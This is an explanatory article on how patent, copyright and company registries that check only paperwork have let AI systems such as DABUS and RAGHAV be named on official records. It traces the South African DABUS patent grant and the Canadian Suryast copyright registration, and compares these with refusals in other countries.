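# How registries that check only paperwork could give AI systems legal recognition

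## What registries check and what it means to be recognised by one

A registry is an office or private company that keeps an authoritative list, such as of patents, copyrights, trademarks, internet domain names or companies. People consult these lists to find out who owns an invention or who may sign for a business, and some legal rights exist only once they are registered. Some registries judge whether an application's content is true and lawful before adding an entry, but many check only that the applicant has completed the form and paid the fee.

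Paperwork-only checks have become a topic in AI governance because AI systems have begun to appear in registry entries. South Africa granted a patent naming an AI called DABUS as inventor, and Canada's copyright office registered an image called *Suryast* with an AI as co-author. No court or legislature in either country had decided beforehand that an AI could be an inventor or an author. Some legal scholars also argue that software could control a US limited liability company (LLC) that has no human owner. These cases raise the question of how much more legal recognition an AI could gain through paperwork alone.

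### One application, two patent offices

In a formal examination, a registry checks that a filing is complete and in the required form, without judging whether its content is true or legally sound. In a substantive examination, it checks the content, such as whether an invention is new or whether a claimed author is legally an author. Patents show the difference best, because an inventor can send the same application to an office that does either kind of examination.

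Suppose an inventor applies for a South African patent on a folding bicycle lock, not knowing that a trade catalogue pictured a near-identical lock ten years ago. She files a description, drawings, her own details and a set of claims (the numbered sentences that define what the patent will cover). Eight to twelve months later, the patent office checks only that the papers meet the formal requirements, according to the *South African Patent System Overview* (2025) by Bergenthuin Attorneys, a law firm. The office then notifies her that it has accepted the application, and she has three months to advertise the acceptance in the patent journal, according to the patent-data company Clarivate. She then gets her patent without anyone having looked in the catalogue.

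The European Patent Office (EPO) starts in much the same way. Staff check for a request for grant, a description, claims, an abstract and any drawings the text refers to. An applicant from outside the member states must also appoint a representative, according to the guidance page *Formal examination and the parts of the patent application*. The procedure then differs. The EPO's *European Patent Guide* says that a search division prepares a report on earlier publications and a preliminary opinion on whether the invention is patentable. This search would probably find the catalogue. If the inventor continues, she requests substantive examination, and her application goes to a division of three technically qualified examiners. One of them normally handles the correspondence, and the full division decides. After a grant, third parties can still file an opposition, and at most one member of the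 division that hears it may have worked on the grant.

On these facts she would likely lose the European application, or have to narrow it to whatever her lock adds to the old one. The South African patent would stand until somebody challenged it in court.

### Why an office would settle for the form

Registries that check only paperwork usually do so because they lack money and trained people. The South African government's *Intellectual Property Policy of the Republic of South Africa Phase I* (2018) attributes the country's "depository system", which grants patents on formalities alone, to resource constraints. Examining inventions takes engineers and chemists, and the state wanted its scarce technical skills for infrastructure and other development work. The cost of checking novelty then falls on whoever cares enough about a particular patent to litigate over it, which is sensible if most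 patents matter only to their owners. A working-group paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) advises states short of scientists and engineers to consider whether an examining office would justify its cost. Many offices are also receiving more applications, and more complex ones, according to WIPO's *Alternatives in Patent Search and Examination* (2014).

The South African policy acknowledges the drawbacks of granting patents without substantive examination. On average South Africa granted 93% of the patents that applicants sought, against 61% in the United States, 51% in the European Union and 29% in Japan; India approved 19% in 2015 and Brazil 14%. These rates are not directly comparable, because applicants file different things in different countries. The policy also cites stronger evidence from a South African university study, which found that a significant number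 of the country's patents would fail under an examining system. The lack of examination also hurts patent owners, who have no assurance that their patents are valid.

South Africa's cabinet approved the policy in May 2018, including a plan to introduce substantive examination. The patent office was still preparing for the change when it issued its *SSE Experiential Learning Notice* (2022), and in April 2025 Bergenthuin Attorneys still described the country as having a depository system. The office has since moved to electronic certificates. According to Managing IP's *A new era*, these should make rights faster to prove without changing the basis for those rights.

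The reasoning for company registries is a little different. The United Nations' *Legislative Guide on Key Principles of a Business Registry* contrasts "approval" systems, where someone verifies that a business meets the legal requirements before it can register, with "declaratory" systems, where the registry records what the founders submit. Approval systems often run under judicial oversight, with notaries or lawyers as intermediaries, and are meant to protect third parties by catching errors early. Declaratory systems cost less to run and spare founders the intermediary's fee. The guide also credits them with reducing the improper use of discretion, and it generally advises legislators not to give registrars discretionary power they do not need. A light check at a company registry can therefore be a deliberate safeguard against officials who might turn away the wrong people when judging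 whether a business deserves to exist.

In much of the United States, the law gives officials no discretion to reject a filing that meets the requirements. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *New Hampshire Business Corporation Act* (2013), the secretary of state, who keeps the state's company records, must file any document that satisfies the filing requirements. This duty is "ministerial", meaning that the official must act once the conditions are met, whatever the likely result. The secretary can refuse a document that falls short, but must return it within 30 days with a short written reason. Accepting a document does not affect its validity or create a presumption that its contents are correct. Oregon's version, *ORS 60.017* (Public.Law), is more explicit and frees the Secretary of State from any need to "verify or inquire into the legality or truth" of a filing.

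These clauses come from the Model Business Corporation Act, a template statute that 33 jurisdictions have adopted in full or nearly so, according to the American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020). Legislatures can choose different rules, as Arizona's did. In the mid-1970s, a bar committee there proposed that a company should exist as soon as its founders filed, with no discretion for the state commission. The legislature instead required the commission to determine first that the founding document met all legal requirements.

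### What an entry does once it is there

How much a light check matters depends on the entry's legal effect. Some entries are constitutive, which means they create the right or the legal person. Company registration is the clearest example. It gives a business an identity that the state recognises, and according to the United Nations guide, an owner must always register the business to separate personal assets from business assets or to limit personal liability. Patents work the same way, since an inventor without a grant has no patent to enforce. Under New Hampshire's statute, the filing creates a corporation but gives no assurance about any statement in the filed document.

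An evidentiary entry creates no right, but courts presume it correct until someone disproves it. Canadian copyright registration works this way. Copyright arises when an author creates a work and fixes it in material form, and registration is voluntary. Under section 53 of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), a certificate of registration is evidence that copyright exists and that the registered person owns it. According to the Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *A guide to copyright*, the office does not verify the claims in an application, accepts no copy of the work, allows pseudonyms and cannot guarantee authorship. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) confirms that the office refuses an application only for failing the formal requirements.

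In practice, a Canadian copyright certificate adds only limited weight to an unchecked claim. Under section 34.1 of the *Copyright Act*, in its 2012 wording, courts in civil cases already presume that copyright subsists and that the author owns it, "unless the contrary is proved", whether or not the copyright is registered. Judges also look at how a registration came about. In a 2016 Federal Court case digested by WestlawNext Canada, a standards organisation sued the publisher P.S. Knight Co. for copying its electrical code, and registered its copyright three days after starting the case. The court would not let the organisation rely on the certificate, but the organisation still won, with help from the presumption of ownership in section 34.

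Other entries have only contractual force. A private operator issues a domain name or an app store account, and no public office backs it. The holder gets what the operator's terms provide, as long as the operator keeps to them. These entries can still matter a great deal in practice, since a developer who loses an app store account may lose most of its customers the same day.

Practice varies by country, so the table gives typical cases.

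| Registry | What it checks | What the entry does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | South Africa: form only. EPO: form, then novelty and other substantive criteria | Creates the right, which a court can later revoke |
| Copyright | Canada: form only | Serves as evidence of a right that already exists |
| Trademarks | Form, and in many countries whether the mark is distinctive and clashes with earlier marks | Creates an exclusive right in most countries; in some, mainly serves as evidence of a right that use created |
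| Domain names | Availability of the name, payment, contact details | Gives contractual use of the name |
| App stores | The developer's details and the app, against the operator's own rules | Gives a contractual account and licence |
| Companies | New Hampshire and Oregon: form only. Approval systems: legal requirements as well | Creates a legal person |

A registry can examine one part of an application closely and ignore another. A trademark examiner, for example, may study the mark carefully without considering whether a person or an AI prepared the application. For an AI, the check that matters is therefore the one on the field of the form where the AI would be named, or where a human would have to be named.

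### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Adult humans and companies qualify. Company registries matter more here than other registries because they create new legal persons on request, whereas a copyright office records a claim about a picture.

Writers on AI often use a looser definition, on which a legal person is anything with rights and duties of its own. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019) shows a problem with this definition. He imagines a legislature that comes to believe household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. If the robots matter morally in themselves, the Act gives them rights on one well-known theory of rights. But animals hold similar rights today, and slaves once did, and lawyers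 class both as non-persons. Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of separable elements, including protection against being someone's property, the ability to own and to contract, and liability to sanctions. An infant has the passive elements, while a competent adult also has the active ones, which concern the capacity to act. An AI could have some elements and lack others. Kurki's cases range from an AI that is a mere tool, like the pen that signs a contract, through an AI that acts as the representative of another legal person, to an AI with the standing of an adult human.

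Scholars disagree about where personhood's bundle of rights and responsibilities comes from, and so about what a registry could confer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a set of rights and responsibilities that society finds it useful to attribute, and allows that several overlapping authorities may confer different sets. A registry could presumably be one of those authorities. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) considers a rival approach, on which an AI's rights would have to rest on its own nature, much as many human rights rest on biological needs. Filing paperwork could not give an AI that nature. Kurki's position has elements of both views. He denies that idols and bodies of water are legal persons, whatever a legislature or court pronounces, because they have no ultimate value. Yet he allows that an AI without such value could be a legal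 person if it could bear legal duties or exercise legal powers. A registry can confer standing on an AI, but that would not make the AI any more deserving of it.

### Named, controlling, holding

An AI's contact with a register can involve three degrees of recognition. The AI is *named* when it appears on a record, *controlling* when it directs a legal person, and *holding* when it has rights itself. News coverage tends to conflate these. Older cases involving animals and company directors help to distinguish them.

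In 1975 a colleague warned the physicist Jack Hetherington that *Physical Review Letters* would not accept "we" in his paper because he was its only author. Rather than retype the paper, Hetherington added his Siamese cat as co-author, under the name F. D. C. Willard. The journal published it, and a French science magazine later published an article under Willard's name alone, but neither publication had any legal consequences.

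Google Scholar, a search index of academic work, listed a more recent cat as an author but later removed the entry. The biologist Reese Richardson and the misconduct expert Nick Wise had attributed fake papers to Larry, Richardson's grandmother's tabby, to expose how easily fraudsters can inflate academic metrics, as Pesquisa FAPESP's *The calculating cat* recounts. Larry's 12 papers gathered nearly 150 citations within a couple of hours, and Google Scholar recognised them as fake after about a week, according to RNZ's *Fake citations causing real-world damage* (2025). Almost a year later, Richardson (2025) wrote in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that Google appeared to have done nothing to curb the method.

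The animal-rights group PETA sued for copyright infringement on behalf of Naruto, a crested macaque who took photographs of himself with an unattended camera. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary of *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) records that a US appeals court found the constitutional requirements for bringing a case satisfied, because the complaint alleged that Naruto was the author and owner of the pictures and had suffered economic harm. He still lost, because the court found that he had no standing under the Copyright Act. The ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case* quotes Judge Carlos Bea's conclusion that all animals lack such standing "since they are not human". No register had named Naruto, but an entry would hardly have helped, because under the statute being listed as an author, or even being one, was not enough to give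 him an author's rights.

A nominee director lends their name to a role that someone or something else performs. The register shows a human director with a real address, and every detail in the entry is correct, but the director takes instructions from somebody the register does not show. If those instructions came from an AI, the entry would look exactly the same.

Company law can recognise the owner behind a nominee, at least where shares are concerned. The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Chapter 607 Revised Model Business Corporation Act* includes a model statute provision that counts as a shareholder both the person in whose name the company has registered the shares and the beneficial owner for whom a nominee holds them. Either can ask a court to decide who validly sits on the board. This helps an owner who wants to come forward but does little to expose a controller who wants to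 stay hidden.

The nominee also shows how unclear the boundary of "controlling" is. A director who signs whatever arrives has given up control, but may leave the same paperwork as one who keeps it by reading each proposal and sometimes refusing. The test has to be whether a human could refuse and in practice would. An AI that controls a company can have it own money, sign contracts and bring lawsuits, which gives the AI much of what holding rights itself would offer. But the rights belong to the company, and the AI loses the use of them as soon as someone else takes over.

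### The argument and what would refute it

The case that registries give AI systems legal standing nobody approved rests on four premises.

1. Some registries admit entries without examining their substance.
2. An entry has legal or practical force until someone challenges it.
3. An AI can appear on an entry, or control what the entry creates, without any official deciding that it should.
4. Later checks do not reliably undo this.

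New Hampshire, Oregon and the Canadian copyright office leave little doubt that some registries don't examine the substance of a filing. The premise could still fail for AI systems if the form's own requirements excluded them. If a form required a natural person's name and identity document, and the clerk rejected any filing without them, an AI could not register even though nobody had weighed the merits of its filing. The wording of particular forms therefore matters a good deal.

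The premise about legal force would be false if entries that name or serve an AI were void from the start, or if nobody relied on them. Whether either is true probably depends on the type of entry. Once a company exists, it can open accounts and sign leases even if its paperwork is flawed, but a copyright certificate that names a doubtful author may be worthless as soon as a defendant challenges it.

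The premise that no official decision was made would be false if a human actually decides at a step the AI cannot avoid, or if a legislature considered the matter and approved it. Old, permissive statutes are harder to judge, because legislators voted for wording that happens to leave room for an AI without having AI in mind. Counting that vote as approval would make the premise false by definition. A fairer test is whether anyone with authority ever considered the question.

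The premise about later checks depends heavily on the word "reliably", so refuting it would require showing that registries or courts routinely remove such entries, soon enough to limit their effects and without waiting for a volunteer to pay for a lawsuit. South Africa's later checks on patents look weak by this standard. Opponents can challenge patentability only in court after grant, and the intellectual property firm Dennemeyer reports arguments that the cost and delay put off individuals and smaller businesses. But an entry's survival tests the premise only if somebody had a reason to remove it. A 1975 physics paper still names a cat as an author because nobody loses anything by leaving it there.

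The four premises could all hold for naming but not for control, or hold for both without giving an AI any rights of its own, so each degree of recognition has to be judged separately. Cases of naming are also easier to find than cases of control. When someone names an AI or a cat on a public record, it tends to become known, often because that person wanted attention. An AI that quietly ran a company through a nominee would leave no such trail, so a short list of known cases cannot show that the practice is rare.

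## How an AI came to be named as a patent inventor in South Africa

Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, built a system he calls DABUS, short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". According to *Invented by AI*, DABUS makes random associations between images, text and other data, and ranks the results by how novel they are compared with databases of existing concepts. When a result passes a threshold, Thaler reviews it, works out what it could be used for and writes a patent application. One result was a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges let several containers lock together. Another was a light that pulses in a pattern meant to attract attention in an emergency.

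On this description, it is debatable whether DABUS invented the container, because working out what an output is for sounds like a large part of inventing. Thaler gave DABUS more credit in papers reproduced in the European Patent Office's *T 0528/25* (2026), stating that it had received only general training in the field and had itself identified what was new about the container. The South African patent office had no procedure for testing either account.

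### From the first filing to the grant

Thaler worked with the Artificial Inventor Project, a group of patent lawyers led by Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey. They filed applications for the container and the light in the UK and at the EPO in October and November 2018. They chose the UK because its office could assess whether an invention was new and inventive before checking formalities such as the inventor's name, according to *Patent*, the project's page tracking the cases. After both applications passed that preliminary assessment, the team named DABUS as the inventor.

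In 2019 the team combined the two inventions in one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT). A PCT applicant files once, through WIPO, and then asks each national office separately for a patent, a step known as entering the national phase. The application named DABUS as inventor and Thaler as owner, and the team eventually took it to 18 jurisdictions.

South Africa's Companies and Intellectual Property Commission (CIPC), which runs the patent office, accepted the application on 24 June 2021, according to IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination*. It published the acceptance in the Patent Journal on 28 July. Publication counts as the grant, according to the intellectual property firm Spoor & Fisher. The journal entry lists Thaler as the applicant and, as quoted in Nixon Peabody's *South Africa and Australia break from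 U.S. and U.K* (2021), lists the inventor as "DABUS, The invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence".

Nobody had hidden anything from the office, then. Anyone who read the inventor's name would have seen that it belonged to a machine.

### What the registrar had to check

South African law requires a patent applicant to do more than name an inventor. The Patents Act does not define "inventor", but it allows only the inventor or someone "acquiring from him the right to apply" to file an application. An applicant who is not the inventor must prove this right with an assignment (a document transferring the rights) or other proof that satisfies the registrar. The applicant must also state how the right was acquired on a declaration, Form P3.

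Thaler's form had the standard wording about an assignment from the inventor struck out, with nothing in its place. Spoor & Fisher's lawyers found no other proof of title in the file. In their view, the CIPC should have rejected the application under its own formal rules, before anyone considered whether a machine can invent.

The main defence of the registrar is that she had no choice. *AI as Inventor Article*, by Adams & Adams, another South African firm, argues that the treaty and earlier office directives barred her from requesting documents proving who the inventor was or how the rights had passed to Thaler. Abbott similarly told IPWatchdog that the office had issued the patent "as required", based on the inventor named in the PCT application. An April 2009 directive gives this defence some support. It excuses applicants from proving an assignment if they are named on both the PCT application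 and the earlier application it builds on, as Thaler was.

Spoor & Fisher read the directive more narrowly, as covering only whether the applicant has changed between one filing and the next, not how the first applicant got the rights from the inventor. If the directive waived all proof, it would contradict the Act and exceed the registrar's powers. The PCT also has a standard declaration of an applicant's entitlement, but Thaler's application included only the declaration that identifies the inventor.

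The treaty seems to have left the registrar some discretion. In IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application*, Chijioke Okorie lists the sections of the Patents Act that treaty rules override when an application comes through the PCT. The section requiring proof of title is not among them. The treaty's rule on naming inventors also refers to national law, so it cannot settle whether South Africa accepts a machine as an inventor.

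Even if the registrar could not ask for evidence, she could see that the application named DABUS as the inventor. Japan's patent office received the same PCT application and ordered Thaler to replace DABUS with a natural person, according to Jones Day's *Tokyo Court Holds AI System Cannot Be Inventor Under Patent Law* (2024). He refused, and the office rejected the application. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre. If anything prevented the South African registrar from objecting, it was probably South Africa's own directives.

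Adams & Adams also suggest that by accepting the application the registrar may have signalled that the executive is willing to fit AI inventors into existing law. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that she had to accept it, since a forced acceptance reveals nothing about her opinion. The office has never given its reasons. Most likely, staff checked that the papers were there and nobody considered whether an AI can be an inventor.

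### The same inventions in other countries

Patent offices and courts elsewhere have almost all refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. The table lists the main rulings. Most of the dates come from the European Patent Office's 2026 decision, the Artificial Inventor Project and Spoor & Fisher.

| Office or court | Date | Stage | Outcome and ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US patent office | April 2020 | Formalities | Refused DABUS: the statute refers to human inventors |
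| US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | August 2022 | Appeal | Upheld the refusal: an inventor must be a natural person |
| EPO, original applications | January 2020; appeal December 2021 | Formalities | Refused DABUS: a machine has no legal capacity |
| EPO, later application naming Thaler | November 2024; appeal February 2026 | Formal check by the examining division | Refused: Thaler's papers contradicted each other |
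| UK Supreme Court | December 2023 | Final appeal on formalities | Refused DABUS: an inventor must be a natural person, and owning the machine gives no title |
| UK High Court | September 2025 | Appeal on later applications naming Thaler | Refused: his accompanying statement undercut the form |
| Federal Court of Australia | July 2021 | Review of the office's refusal | Accepted DABUS: nothing in the Act excludes a machine |
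| Full Federal Court of Australia | April 2022 | Appeal | Reversed that ruling: an inventor must be a natural person |
| German Federal Court of Justice | June 2024 | Final appeal on formalities | Refused DABUS, accepted Thaler |
| Swiss Federal Administrative Court | June 2025 | Appeal | Refused DABUS, accepted Thaler |
| Canadian Patent Appeal Board | June 2025 | Review before grant | Refused DABUS: an inventor must be a natural person |
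| Supreme Court of Japan | March 2026 | Final appeal on formalities | Dismissed the appeal: Thaler had ignored an order to name a human |

Some of these disputes continue. Thaler has appealed to Canada's Federal Court (GreyB, *Appeal Filed*, 2025), and the project lists further appeals in Brazil, China, New Zealand and South Korea. He has no appeals left in the United States on the patent or in a parallel copyright case, which the Supreme Court declined to hear in March 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

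Most of the refusals in the table were made on formal grounds, so South Africa's lack of substantive examination doesn't explain its grant well, although many commentators cite it. The European Patent Office assesses the inventor's name before substantive examination and independently of it, according to its *Press Communiqué on decisions J 8/20 and J 9/20*. The UK applications passed a preliminary check on novelty and inventiveness, then failed over the form that names the inventor. A formal check can therefore keep an AI off a register if the form requires the inventor to be a person and someone reads the answer.

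Judges have disagreed about how much such a form requires. When the UK Court of Appeal ruled against Thaler in 2021, Lord Justice Birss dissented. He agreed that only a person can be an inventor, but thought the statute required an applicant only to state whom he genuinely believed the inventor to be. Birss considered it enough that Thaler believed there was no human inventor and had said so. The two other judges held that the form required Thaler to identify a person and that he had failed to do so. If Birss's reading had prevailed, the UK office would have had to let the application through this formal check, as South Africa's did.

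### What a formal check cannot catch

After losing over DABUS at the EPO, Thaler filed a divisional application (one split off from an earlier application). This time the form named him as the inventor, but he attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". The EPO's board of appeal refused the application in February 2026 because it could not tell from these papers whom he was naming. The board described the check as "merely a formal assessment", and under the EPO's rules, staff are not to verify whether the named inventor is the true one.

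During the earlier examination hearing, the chairman twice invited Thaler to file another version, and he declined. In January 2026, less than a month before the appeal hearing, he submitted a form with his name and no addendum. The board ruled that this came too late, but acknowledged that it might have solved the problem with the inventor's name. Had Thaler filed that form at the start and not mentioned DABUS, it would probably have passed. Meshandren Naidoo, a South African patent scholar, recounts in The Conversation that Thaler once received a patent for a toothbrush by listing himself as the inventor, though he credited an earlier AI system with designing it.

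The EPO's check therefore stops applicants who say that a machine made the invention, but has little effect on those who don't. The project points out that misrepresenting the inventor can be a crime in the United States and Canada, which is some deterrent, though someone would first have to discover the misrepresentation.

Small differences between forms can decide the outcome. In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Thaler name himself as inventor with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, and treated the note as legally irrelevant. He offered the same German sentence to the European Patent Office (EPO) and lost. The EPO's form is for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one, so the board could not rule out that he meant DABUS as a second inventor. The German form also covers applicants who made the invention themselves, and Thaler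 had stated on its second page that the inventor was the applicant.

The German and Swiss courts allow patents on inventions made with AI, provided the named inventor is human. Under the German ruling, a human who significantly influenced the result can be the inventor even if an AI made the main contribution. The court left open whether building or owning the system would be enough. According to the more specific test in the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies by contributing substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognising the outcome as a patentable invention and applying for the patent.

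In the UK, by contrast, the High Court ruled against Thaler in September 2025. Pinsent Masons report that the patent office had argued he could not now become the inventor, because he had always maintained that DABUS devised the invention.

The German approach depends on the factual claim that no system searches for inventions without some human preparation or influence, which the court based on the state of science in 2024. As AI agents need less direction, the human contribution could shrink to typing a request, and courts would have to decide whether that still counts as significant influence. For now, these rulings give applicants a good reason to name a human and leave the AI out.

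The EPO's wording may also leave a gap. *T 0528/25* (2026), from the patent blog Just Patent Law, notes that the board asked for a "legally capable person" rather than a "human". In legal English that phrase can include companies, so the blog speculates that an AI might qualify if a national law gave it legal capacity. The gap looks narrow, since the EPO's rules also require an inventor's family name and given names.

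### What Thaler owns

The South African grant gave DABUS no rights, and Thaler never asked for any on its behalf. "Machines should not own patents," he told the EPO in 2019, adding that they have no legal personality and cannot own property. The register lists DABUS as the inventor, but Thaler owns the patent and is the only person who can enforce it.

Thaler's patent right is real but open to challenge. Anyone can apply to the Court of the Commissioner of Patents to revoke the patent, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor*. The grounds include lack of novelty or inventiveness, but the most obvious is that Thaler was not entitled to apply, since by his own account he is not the inventor.

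The hardest legal problem in the case is how Thaler got rights to the invention. If DABUS made it, he must have got them from DABUS, but a machine has no rights to pass on. Thaler first told the EPO that he was DABUS's employer, then changed this to "successor in title", meaning someone who takes over a right from its previous holder. The EPO's receiving section rejected both claims because a machine cannot be an employee or transfer a right.

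On appeal, Thaler tried leaving out the inventor and claiming the patent as the machine's owner. In the European Patent Office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the board accepted that the duty to name an inventor arguably does not apply if there is no human inventor. Thaler still lost, because he had to show where his right came from and owning a machine does not make someone its successor. The board acknowledged the awkward consequence that an AI's invention might meet every test of patentability while nobody had a right to the patent.

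Thaler's lawyers answered with the old property rule that the owner of a thing owns what it produces, as a farmer owns her cows' calves. In the UK Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Arnold replied that the rule covers only tangible property. He knew of no rule that gave the owner of a machine the intangible ideas it generated, and the UK Supreme Court later agreed.

### The case for the South African grant

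No South African court has ruled on whether an AI system can be an inventor. Thaldar and Naidoo (2021) argue in *AI inventorship* that the office reached the right legal result in granting the patent, "whether intentional or not". South African courts interpret statutes according to their purpose, and under the government's 2018 intellectual property policy, such rights are meant to promote innovation, research and economic growth. In their view, patents on inventions made by AI would serve those purposes, so "inventor" should include AI systems, even though the Act calls the inventor "him".

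On title, they point out that the Act requires proof of the applicant's authority but not an assignment. South African law also gives the owner of a thing its fruits and offspring, which would make Thaler the owner of whatever DABUS produced. They reject the EPO's assumption that an inventor must be able to hold rights. If a human inventor dies before filing, the application must still name her, though she is no longer a legal person, and the patent goes to her estate.

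The example of the dead inventor is weaker than it looks, because her estate took over rights she had while she was alive, and DABUS never had any. The argument about fruits does not depend on this example and has some independent support. Adams & Adams note that an invention exists as a trade secret before anyone applies for a patent, so ordinary property law might decide who owns it at that stage. But they also identify an obstacle in the wording of the South African Act, which says "acquire" and so may imply a deliberate act such as an assignment. The Australian judge who accepted DABUS relied on a statute under which an applicant may "derive" title from the inventor.

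Okorie objects that a purposive reading should also account for why the law requires an inventor's name. If one reason is to make someone answerable for choices made while inventing, naming a machine defeats that purpose.

Thaldar and Naidoo also relied heavily on the Australian judgment, which they believed had vindicated the South African office. The full Federal Court reversed it less than five months after their article appeared, and Australia's High Court refused a further appeal that November. The purposive argument can still be made without the precedent, because South African courts are free to read their own statute differently. But it does not cure the defect that Spoor & Fisher found. Even if owning DABUS could count as proof of title, Thaler still had to submit that proof, and the file contains none.

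Naidoo goes further in The Conversation. He accepts that the office may have made a mistake, but thinks that government policies favouring innovation suggest otherwise, and that the grant could turn out to be "a strategic masterclass". This is speculation, because the office has not explained the grant. The policies can show that the government wanted more innovation, but they are poor evidence that anyone at the registry applied them to this form.

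### Whether the patent has survived and what may change

In March 2026, the Artificial Inventor Project still listed the South African patent as issued. The list comes from Thaler's own side and does not show whether he has paid the renewal fees needed to keep the patent in force. There is no public report of anyone applying to revoke it. In *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia*, Oriakhogba (2021) asked whether the grant could withstand judicial scrutiny, and that question still appears to be open.

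The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the patent is valid. As with the physics paper that names a cat as an author, the entry may remain only because nobody has a reason to remove it. The people most likely to want the patent revoked are competitors hoping to sell fractal food containers in South Africa, and there may be none.

South Africa has moved slowly towards examining patents. According to Adams & Adams' *South Africa Prepares Major Patent and Design Law Reforms*, the CIPC and the trade department held a workshop on a new Patents Bill on 23 September 2025 and expected to present the bill to parliament in early 2026. The bill would phase in substantive examination, starting with technical fields where the office has enough examiners. Chambers' *Patent Litigation 2026* (2026) still described the bill as anticipated.

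Substantive examination alone might not have stopped the DABUS grant. Examiners would have compared the container with earlier containers, and the UK office's preliminary assessment suggests that the container might have passed. An examiner who spent hours on the file would be more likely to notice the inventor's name, but could object only if the law or the office's directives allowed it. The bill's provision for third-party comments may matter more. As Chambers describes it, the office would publish applications on filing, so outsiders could point out a machine inventor before the grant instead of going to court afterwards.

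### Other countries with light checks

South Africa's patent office is the only one to have recognised DABUS as an inventor, according to *Who can be an inventor?*, a note from the Swiss university USI. Three other countries came close enough to be worth comparing.

Switzerland is the best test of whether light examination is enough to get an AI named as an inventor. When Thaler applied, the Swiss office granted national patents without examining novelty or inventive step. It still refused to accept DABUS as the inventor, and the court upheld that part of its decision.

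Germany registered the container as a utility model in 2022, and the project counts this among its successes. A utility model is cheaper and shorter-lived than a patent, and the German office registers one without checking novelty or inventive step. Applicants also do not have to name an inventor. Thaler could therefore get the right without the office recognizing DABUS in any capacity, which makes this a poor precedent for AI inventorship.

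In Saudi Arabia, the office accepted the application at the formalities stage but later refused it, and the project now lists that refusal as final. This is the closest any registry in the DABUS cases has come to correcting itself, though the office had not granted a patent.

Israel and Austria do not require applicants to disclose an inventor, according to the project, so an applicant there could leave the AI unmentioned without making a false statement. Cyprus and Monaco have reported that they allow a company to be an inventor. A company run by an AI could perhaps be named as the inventor in those countries, although nobody seems to have tried it.

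Few of the offices in Thaler's campaign grant patents on formalities alone, as South Africa's does. Most of his 18 jurisdictions have examining offices, and they don't include Nigeria, which also checks only formalities. Oriakhogba examined how Nigerian law would treat DABUS in a separate 2021 article, but the Nigerian registry has never had to decide the question.

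## The AI listed as co-author on Canada's copyright register

Canada's copyright register has listed an AI as a co-author of the image *Suryast* (Hindi for "sunset") since 1 December 2021. The entry gives two authors at the same address in India: Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer from New Delhi, and the RAGHAV Artificial Intelligence Painting App. Only Sahni is listed as an owner, so the AI is named on the record but has no ownership, as with DABUS in South Africa.

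Unlike the South African patent, this entry has drawn a legal challenge. In July 2024 the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a law clinic at the University of Ottawa, asked the Federal Court to remove or amend it. The court papers show how the entry got onto the register and how hard it is to remove.

### How Sahni made the image

RAGHAV, created by Raghav Gupta, performs neural style transfer, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another. According to the *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*, a brief from Sahni's Canadian law firm, Deeth Williams Wall, Sahni gave RAGHAV three inputs. He supplied a sunset photograph he had taken on his phone in 2020, framed so that the sky filled the upper two thirds. He chose Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, which is out of copyright, as the style image, and set a number for how strongly the app should apply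 its style to the photograph. The app's neural network then combined the photograph's content with the painting's textures and patterns, and Sahni did not modify the result.

Nobody disputes these facts, only whose work the result was. CIPPIC points out in its *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant* that Sahni swore the app had "performed" the interpretation of his inputs, and that Gupta swore a user may not be able to control what it generates. That testimony supports listing RAGHAV as an author but weakens Sahni's own claim to be one.

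### What happened in India, Canada and the United States

On LinkedIn, Sahni described his registrations as "legal test cases". India's copyright office registered *Suryast* in November 2020 with RAGHAV as a co-author, then issued a notice of withdrawal a year later, according to CIPPIC's *Notice of Application* (2024). The legal effect of that notice is unclear. Mishra writes in *Who owns the machine's imagination?* (2026) that the office withdrew only the AI's status and left Sahni as sole author. But CIPPIC told the Canadian court in 2025 that the Indian registration was still publicly listed.

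Canada registered the copyright the month after India's withdrawal notice. Sahni filled in an online form and paid the fee, and the Canadian Intellectual Property Office (CIPO) processed the application automatically. CIPO does not verify applicants' claims, and it told CIPPIC that it generates certificates for online applications "instantaneously". Nothing in this process would have alerted anyone to the Indian notice.

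The US Copyright Office examines applications and requires a copy of the work. It refused to register *Suryast*, and in December 2023 its Review Board rejected Sahni's second request for reconsideration. The Board found that the app, not Sahni, generated the image, and that an AI cannot be an author.

The Office bases its human-authorship rule on Supreme Court precedent. In an 1879 decision on trademarks, the Court described copyright as protecting "the fruits of intellectual labor" that come from the creative powers of the mind. Thaler challenged the rule with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image he said his AI had made alone. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the Office's refusal to register the image, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

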